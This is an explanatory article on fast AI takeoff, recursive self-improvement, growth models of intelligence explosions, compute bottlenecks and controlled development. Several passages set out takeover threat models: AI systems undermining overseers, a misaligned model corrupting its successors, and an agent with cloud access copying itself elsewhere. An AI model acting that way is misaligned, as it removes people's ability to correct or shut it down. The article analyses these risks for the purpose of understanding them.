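# Fast AI takeoff, loss of control to successor models, and the case for controlled development

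## The argument and its terms

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. Some researchers expect this period to be short, because AI systems that are good at research could work on AI itself, and each new system would help build a better one. A takeoff of weeks or months would leave governments, companies and the public little time to adjust, and people might no longer be able to correct or shut down the resulting systems. One proposed safeguard is to keep such systems under the control of developers who can slow, test and stop them. Critics doubt that any developer could keep that control for long, and some think it would be dangerous for developers to have it.

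### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

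Good attached a condition to that last claim: the machine has to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not assume that people would work out how to control it by themselves. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually drop this condition. An earlier version of the argument, in Good's 1959 IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had already left open whether the explosion would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

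In 1965 Good nonetheless favoured building such a machine, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. By 1998 Good had reversed this view. In an award biography that Barrat later obtained from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" in that opening should be "extinction", and argued that international competition made a machine takeover impossible to prevent.

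For half a century all this was speculation, but by 2026 the leading models could program, do mathematics and research, and work coherently for long stretches. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), considers these abilities enough to make Good's loop plausible. Companies had also begun to pursue it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. It also says that a system able to design its own successor could arrive before most institutions are ready.

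### The terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Nearly all current models learn to do this from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to improve the outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, and the developer then has no practical way to recall the copies. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres, which cost money and take time to build.

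A successor model is one that an earlier model built or helped to build. When successors go on to build better successors, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. The term has a narrow and a wide sense. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), it means a single system repeatedly improving itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for any loop of this kind, including one in which people still do almost all of the work and one in which the gains quickly fade. The wide sense is more useful here because it already covers current systems. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which progress keeps getting faster for a time. Whether a loop leads to an explosion or its gains fade depends on how much each round of improvement helps the next, which researchers study with growth equations.

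"Fast" and "slow" cause more confusion because writers measure different things, so two people can expect the same future and label it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two well-known definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, calling minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano measures economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would feel very fast to anyone living through it.

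Because the question is whether institutions can keep up, it makes sense to distinguish fast from slow takeoff by how quickly institutions can adjust. A fast takeoff lasts weeks or months, too short for them to adjust, while a slow takeoff takes years or longer. Both terms describe how quickly the abilities of AI systems grow. Sarma (2017) stresses in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that this is different from how quickly the world visibly changes. A takeoff could happen entirely inside a laboratory while life outside went on much as before, and outsiders would then know little about it until the developer decided to release something.

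Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions. The argument about fast takeoff mostly concerns the active kind.

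### Quick progress, a sudden jump and a takeover

People often confuse quick progress, a sudden jump, and a takeover. Quick progress means that AI capabilities improve at a high rate. A sudden jump is a break with the previous trend, in which the next system is far more capable than anyone would have predicted by extending that trend. A takeover is a loss of control in which AI systems end up with the decisive say over what happens.

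A jump can happen without a feedback loop. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an attempt to map where experts disagree, gives the example of copying a human brain into software. A copy that is 99% finished would presumably have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities, so the last step would bring most of the gain. Surplus hardware is another route. If plenty of chips are already available when the first human-level system arrives, its owner can run many copies at once.

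Progress can also be fast without a jump, continuing earlier trends and spread over many developers with none far ahead. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarizes the positions of well-known participants in the debate, who combine these features differently. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion and a jump, with capability concentrated in very few systems. Christiano expects an explosion without a jump, and capability spread among many systems. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither an explosion nor a jump, but thinks the economy could start doubling every few weeks or months.

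Takeover is distinct from both takeoff and loss of control. If the new systems did what their makers intended, even a takeoff of a few days would involve no takeover, and Sarma prefers a very fast takeoff on that assumption. Loss of control can also happen without a fast takeoff. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a gradual route, in which AI systems accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. Every takeover is a loss of control, but many ways of losing control would leave nobody in charge. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), enough disruption from AI would cause people to lose control even if no AI system gained it.

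### The four premises

With these distinctions in place, the argument needs four premises.

1. AI can do most of the research that produces a better model.
2. The resulting loop gives large gains in capability within months.
3. The successor's aims are not reliably those that its makers intended.
4. The successor's greater capability becomes power in the world before people can respond.

If all four premises hold, people could lose control of a successor model before they had time to act. Loss of control is possible rather than certain because aims that are not reliably right (premise 3) may still turn out right.

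The word "most" in premise 1 matters. Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean. By its account, Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains clearly weaker at choosing what to pursue. One of the main points in dispute is whether this remaining work is minor or the most important part. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 above 60%. Conitzer raises an awkward intermediate case, in which AI does all the work and people only approve each step. If they cannot follow what they are approving, their approval may provide little oversight.

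Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Good's passage gives a reason to expect better machines but no figure for how much better or how soon. The speed of takeoff depends heavily on the generation time, the length of one trip around the loop. If designing, training and checking a successor takes three months, the loop goes around only four times in a year, and each trip has to produce a large improvement for takeoff to be fast. If a trip takes a week, modest gains can add up. People can measure how much AI speeds up research today, but a measured speed-up does not by itself establish that the loop will run away.

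A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Premise 3 is that makers cannot rule this out. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a model can become misaligned. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want, and the model learns the stand-in, or the model may draw the wrong lesson from good examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

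Self-improvement raises a further worry because a flawed model would shape the next one. Anthropic describes a future in which today's rare cases of misalignment compound across generations, growing more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. Ord adds that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all of its descendants. Anthropic also allows that capable, well-aligned models might find better alignment methods than people have, or be wise enough to stop if they find none.

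Premise 4 connects ability to power, but the two are different. A system's power in the world depends on where people put it, including how important the machinery it touches is, what channels it has to the outside, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing could try to copy itself elsewhere, while a customer-service chatbot has no such opportunity. At a workshop on the subject in October 2026, Conitzer found that participants pictured quite different kinds of power. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers, others imagined AI running factories and robots by itself, and others imagined an AI whose thinking people could no longer follow. Someone who accepts the first picture may well reject the other two.

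The premises are not independent either. According to Ord, a faster loop would probably speed up the building of capable AI more than it would speed up safety research or society's ability to respond. Bigger steps between releases would also leave less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable systems. Premises 3 and 4 are therefore more plausible if premise 2 is true. If premise 2 is false, the fast version of the argument fails, but a slower loss of control remains possible. If only premise 3 is false, the takeoff still happens, and whoever instructs the successor gains the new power.

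Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the abilities to cause them or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Controlled development and its limits

Controlled development is development in which an identifiable developer decides how a model is trained, used, released and withdrawn. The case for it is that such a developer can take steps that bear on three of the argument's premises. It can limit the compute that goes into the next round or wait between rounds (premise 2), test a successor before letting it work on the one after (premise 3), and keep the successor away from important systems or shut it down (premise 4). Ord lists measures of this sort that a law or a company's own policy could impose, including a limit on how much capability may rise per month and compulsory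 pauses at set levels. None of these measures affects premise 1, since the model is just as good at research whether or not anyone restrains it.

The claim is comparative, so its defenders need to show only that the danger is smaller with such a developer than without one. But they have to assume that the developer will use its powers and that its tests can catch a model whose aims are wrong.

But a developer restrains only its own model. If the leading developer is three months ahead of the next and pauses for six, a rival that keeps going will catch up halfway through and lead for the rest of the pause. Anthropic concedes that a pause by any one laboratory, including itself, would mainly change who leads, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It therefore calls for a slowdown that several developers join and can verify. Falling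 costs also make one developer's restraint less effective, though more slowly. As chips improve and developers learn to get more capability out of the same compute, a model that only one company could afford to build becomes affordable to many, and some of them may publish the weights.

How long restraint matters therefore depends on the developer's lead, which people can measure in months or in capability. These measures diverge in a fast takeoff because, as Ord observes, self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. The leader could then use a three-month lead to do far more safety work, with far more capable help, than it could today. It would also be far more tempted to use that time to pull further ahead.

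## How AI that builds better AI could make progress accelerate

Premise 2, that the loop produces large gains within months, depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next and on how long each cycle takes (the generation time).

### One trip around the loop

Suppose a developer wants its next model to learn more from the same amount of compute. The current model proposes a change to the training method, writes the code, runs a small experiment and judges from the results whether to keep the change. Many copies do this at once, each testing a different idea. The developer then trains the next model with the changes that worked. If the new model is better, it chooses and runs experiments more skilfully. If it only needs less compute to run, the same chips can run more copies of it. Either way, the developer can put more research labour into the model after that.

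Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves. Better chips, for example, ran better chip-design software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI may differ in how much of the work it can take over. As AI replaces people on more research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger share of the process. They estimate that once AI can do expert-level research at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. The paper focuses on software (algorithms, data and training methods) because a developer can use an improved model for further research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

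But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy model to show how the two effects compete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. The three doublings then last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The first three doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many would fit into eight months. Progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the work needed for each doubling.

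### The growth equation

Researchers usually write the loop as a single equation:

growth in A per month = k × A^r

A is the level of AI capability, or of software efficiency, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly the current level feeds back into further growth. With r = 0, A rises by the same amount every month. With r = 1, growth is proportional to A, so A grows exponentially with a constant doubling time. Each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1.

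If A grows at a rate of kA^r, its percentage growth rate is kA^(r−1). Each doubling of A multiplies that percentage rate by 2^(r−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months. With r = 1.2, the next four take about 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 and 3.4 months, so all five take about 23 months, compared with 30 at a constant pace. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and all five take about 40 months.

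With r = 1.2, progress keeps accelerating after the initial saving of seven months over two years. The doubling time halves every five doublings, so the next five take under 12 months and the five after those under 6. All later doublings, however many, fit within about 46 months of the start, when the curve reaches infinity at what mathematicians call a singularity.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that such a curve may fit well for a while, perhaps across a huge range of capability, until some limit the equation leaves out takes effect. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population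 was still finite when Li and colleagues wrote their paper a month before that date.

### Where the exponent comes from

Several recent models take r from a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Its central equation is:

growth in A per month = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find as A rises. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes the percentage growth rate fall over time. Jones argued that growth was steady in the past because the number of researchers kept rising.

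If AI does all the research, the workforce rises with A itself. Research labour then equals compute (C) times software efficiency: L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

growth in A per month = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant and takes the place of k. This gives the simple growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies progress by 2^λ, but it also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides progress by 2^β. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 gives the accelerating case above (r = 1.2) and β = 0.8 gives the slowing one (r = 0.8).

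Eth and Davidson define r differently, as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In Jones's terms, this is λ/β. The threshold is still 1, because λ/β exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. But the two cases just described, which have an r of 1.2 and 0.8 by the first definition, have an r of 1.5 and 0.75 by this one.

The second definition has the advantage that people can estimate r before AI does all the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for related fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Chan and colleagues cite newer central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that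 if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Progress that now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

All of these figures come from a period when researchers also had more compute every year. Assuming compute stays fixed, Forethought lowered its best guess from about 1 to 4 to about 0.5 to 2, a range that includes both outcomes.

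The equation also doesn't fully capture what people worry about. If A is efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of equally clever researchers, which Ord calls a labour explosion. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. That is much harder to model because there is no settled scale for intelligence.

### Why the length of each trip matters

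The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if a model became slightly better at every instant. In August 2026, Ord published a correction based on the fact that a real loop goes in steps, because a successor can't contribute until it exists. Some loops take decades (inventing a new way to make chips), others months (improving the main training run) or seconds (rewriting the software through which a model uses its tools).

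If every trip takes the same time, only a finite number of trips fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so A cannot reach infinity by any date. It can still grow extremely fast. An equation that gives a singularity in continuous time, such as the one with r = 2, gives doubly exponential growth in steps, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Li and colleagues keep the equation continuous but add a fixed delay before improvements take effect, and find that any such delay also removes the singularity.

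For A to reach infinity in finite time, generation time has to shrink towards zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take 2 years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster machines and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that 6 months, and so on. The infinite series adds up to 4 years. The table compares this series with one in which no doubling can take less than 3 months.

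| Doubling | Length, no floor (months) | Complete at month | Length, 3-month floor (months) | Complete at month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4 | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 3 | 48 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 47.25 | 3 | 51 |
| 7 | 0.375 | 47.6 | 3 | 54 |
| All later ones | shrinking to zero | 48 | 3 each | never |

The two series are identical for the first 45 months. At month 48, the first is infinite and the second is 32 times its starting level. After that, the second grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year.

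That outcome assumes each trip multiplies A by the same factor, which Ord finds quite plausible. If each trip only added a fixed amount, growth would eventually become linear. If the factor kept rising, growth would stay faster than exponential but never reach infinity.

In Ord's general result, a singularity requires both the lengths of all the trips to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up without limit. Trips can keep getting shorter without meeting the first condition. If they took 12 months, then 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on (12 divided by the number of the trip), their total length would grow without limit, so there would be no singularity.

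This bears on a disagreement about training time. Chan and colleagues put current training runs at up to three months or more. Eth and Davidson thought that the need to train each new model would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. Developers could use a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency, for example, to make a run three times shorter and give the model ten times more effective training. Eth and Davidson wrote that run times could approach zero as long as each run is somewhat faster than the last. The 12-month series shows that this condition is too weak, and Ord expects training time to hit a floor anyway. Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, which makes for much shorter improvement loops. Ord replies that the shortest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research and would soon run out of gains if the rest stayed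 the same.

If he is right, an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Before it starts, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, generation time falls from human to machine timescales, and growth is faster than exponential. Once generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability nears some ceiling and levels off. The ceiling could be the limit of what any intelligence can do, or something much lower, such as the best that neural networks can achieve on existing chips.

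In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he does not think the mathematics makes the process safe. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. In the example with the floor, sixteenfold growth a year would easily be a fast takeoff. Control depends on how much capability arrives before people can react, and that can be too much even if growth never becomes infinite.

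People can also influence generation time. It includes the time a developer spends testing a successor model before putting it to work, so a rule requiring such tests sets a minimum generation time.

### Forethought's estimates of size and speed

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, tries to quantify the process. Its scenario begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It assumes that compute then stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe. Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations, drawing inputs at random from the ranges below.

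| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r (software doublings per doubling of total research) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour (doublings in pace per doubling of labour) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. For four months, the figures are about 40% and 10%. Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and the first ChatGPT.

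The initial speed-up is much smaller than the increase in labour. Thirty systems thinking 30 times as fast provide 900 times as much labour, but in a simple model of research this speeds up progress only about 15 times, because researchers duplicate work and share the same compute for experiments. Surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. The paper uses a cautious median of 8, partly because earlier systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

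To estimate r, they began with Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it to 2.8 because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing in their scenario, and to 1.7 because researchers no longer get ever larger hardware to design for. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 because they expect improvements to be harder to find by 2030. Each step is a judgement, and the result is so close to 1 that a modest change to one of them would turn acceleration into slowdown.

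The distance to the limits is even more uncertain, as the authors acknowledge. They assume that training the first such AI takes about 10^28 calculations, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. That suggests room for a ten-thousandfold gain just to match human learning. They allow for further gains of ten-thousandfold to ten-billionfold because brains get little data, much of it irrelevant to research, and face biological constraints that computers do not.

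Forethought assumes that software has recently accounted for half of AI progress, so with compute fixed, three years of overall progress in one year means six years of software progress. The median initial speed-up of 8 times is enough for that if the pace roughly holds for a year. Acceleration adds little in the median case, because each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the limit. The 60% estimate therefore depends mostly on how much faster research becomes when AI first takes it over. Ten years of progress in one would require software to advance at an average of 20 times its recent pace over the year, which takes either an initial speed-up near the top of the range or an acceleration that lasts.

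So someone who doubts that r is above 1 can still accept much of the first estimate. The earlier Forethought report also argues that progress can be very fast for a while even as it slows down. If the first doubling of software takes a month and r is only 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Some of the assumptions make the result too low, above all the assumption that compute stays fixed. Others may make it too high, including the assumption that more effective compute will keep improving models as much as it has so far. The result was broadly the same in a version where AI takes over research gradually and in another where each new model has to be trained from scratch.

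### When an acceleration would sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask what current data imply about the loop. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if the percentage growth rate keeps rising with no increase in human labour or compute. In the simple growth equation, this means r is above 1. But they do not assume that AI does all the research, so the condition can also apply to today's mixed teams of people and AI.

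Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links and multiply their strengths together. The first is how much software efficiency rises when research effort rises. They set this at 1, meaning that doubling effort doubles efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a model's capability rises with software efficiency. They measure capability with Epoch's index, which combines many tests into a single score, and estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third is how much each extra point adds to research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort, which they estimate requires about 15% more research productivity per point.

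They estimate that each point actually raised productivity by about 9%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and engineers at the company reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold. The authors think even fourfold is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and the most recent points probably raised productivity more than the early ones. Chan and colleagues, citing this work, conclude that newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

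The 9% figure is better evidence about the present than about next year. Two of the paper's authors discussed an earlier version in a July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and described the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They had looked at several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out and found none of the evidence overwhelming, so they could not rule out a long and rapid one.

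A real acceleration can also stop early. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will help with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls only to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency does not quite double. Nearly all the remaining cost is then in the other process, so making the first one even cheaper gains almost nothing. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

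The loop might also improve some abilities much more than others. It depends on AI being good at finding better algorithms, work that a computer can largely check by running tests. The equations don't require AI to improve equally at running a company or judging a political situation. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they allow that a narrow system might discover methods that quickly improve other abilities too. This matters for the argument about control because very fast progress in AI research would not by itself show how capable the successor is at everything else.

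The calibration leaves out the feedback loop through revenue. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, and those chips are used to make better models. The fuller equations include this loop, but it works more slowly than the software loop.

### How early anyone could tell

Slower institutions would have a better chance of responding in time if an acceleration gave clear warning, but Ord shows that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether growth is heading for a singularity unless one already knows the form of the growth equation. For example, if capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would never reach infinity in finite time, even though the growth looks like an explosion.

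The choice of measure can also mislead. Suppose engineers track how long an AI system works, on average, before it makes a mistake. That number goes to infinity when the system becomes perfectly reliable at the tasks in the test. But such reliability is an ordinary achievement, and the system might still be poor at learning new tasks.

In Li and colleagues' version of the growth equation, improvements arrive at random moments, more often as capability rises. The threshold is the same, but the singularity has a range of possible dates instead of a single one. As the date approaches, the uncertainty in a forecast shrinks but remains the same fraction of the time left. If an estimate of ten months to go is uncertain by four months, an estimate of one month to go is uncertain by about twelve days.

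Li and colleagues also calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell acceleration from steady growth with reasonable confidence. If each improvement raises capability by 10% and r is about 1.39 by the first definition, their formula gives about 29 improvements for a 5% chance of error. By then, capability has grown roughly sixteenfold. The calculation assumes that the observer sees every improvement immediately and already knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be, but real observers would know far less. They intend such values as illustrations rather than forecasts.

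Better data from inside the companies would help. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and the later training in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

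## What could slow or stop the acceleration

The growth equation assumes that once AI does the research, labour is all that research needs. But researchers also need data and compute for experiments, some steps may be hard to automate, and good ideas may become harder to find. Any of these could slow progress, but slower progress can still accelerate. If a shortage makes every round of improvement take 50% longer, each round can still be shorter than the one before. Acceleration ends only if the shortage slows research by a larger factor as AI improves.

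### The objection that nothing improves itself

Some sceptics doubt that the feedback loop exists. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the idea speculative and asks what the "self" refers to. That is a fair complaint about the name, but the growth equation assumes only that one generation of models speeds up work on the next.

For decades critics could also say that no system had ever done this, but by 2026 that was no longer true. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. They also describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that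 experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. So a loop exists, and the dispute is about how strong it can get.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers mostly learn what works by trying it, and trying it takes compute. A developer that suddenly had a million AI researchers but no new chips might find most of them waiting for a turn. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a constant-elasticity formula:

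Y = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour (human or AI) and a is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. Y, K and L are scaled so that today's values equal 1.

If ρ is above zero, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but if ρ is below zero, adding labour can raise the pace of research only up to a ceiling. With ρ = −1, for example, L^ρ is 1/L, which shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With a = 0.5 and K = 1, the sum in brackets shrinks towards 0.5 and Y rises towards 0.5^(−1), or 2, so unlimited labour would at most double the pace of research. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. The table gives the pace of software progress, as a multiple of today's, for different amounts of labour on the same chips.

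| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

Ten times the labour roughly doubles or triples the pace whatever the value of ρ. With a million times the labour, the speedup depends almost entirely on ρ, and nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ for AI research. Epoch AI therefore used an estimate of about −0.4, implied by a study of American manufacturing, as Tom Davidson recounts in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch concluded that at this value an explosion driven by software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Estimates from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

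Davidson doubts that we can learn much about AI research from factories. In the underlying studies, the ratio of labour to capital usually varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also count workers without measuring how clever or fast they are. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that raising everyone at a company to the level of its best employee would speed up progress about sixfold. Estimates over longer periods are also closer to zero, possibly because firms reorganise production around whatever they have plenty of. A factory may need years to do that, but fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in weeks.

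Davidson expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0 mainly because lower values imply ceilings he finds implausible. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could surely speed up progress more than tenfold by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping failures early. His estimate of ρ therefore rests on an intuition about the ceiling, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low one. He infers that compute would not matter much until late in an explosion. In the table, however, a thousandfold increase in labour already gives only a third as much speed at ρ = −0.2 as at ρ = 0.

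Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other at AI companies. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, one can replace the other fairly easily. The measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If σ is above 1, a fixed supply of compute puts no ceiling on research output. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

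They then tried a second version, which replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run. Such experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour cannot replace experiments at all. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have caused one without AI.

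Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies. Because companies rarely publish how much compute goes to research, Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what goes to training, based on one news report about OpenAI. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Pricing compute differently also lowered the first estimate to 0.89, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could resolve the question by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster they would go with twice as much of either.

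The two versions differ on whether small experiments are enough. Better software reduces the compute needed for any given experiment, but it does the same for the main training run, and a developer usually uses that saving for a larger run, so the number of experiments at close to full size stays the same. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet software progress did not slow down. But an OpenAI researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Chan and colleagues consider the question open. They add that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion.

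### Software that only pays off in larger training runs

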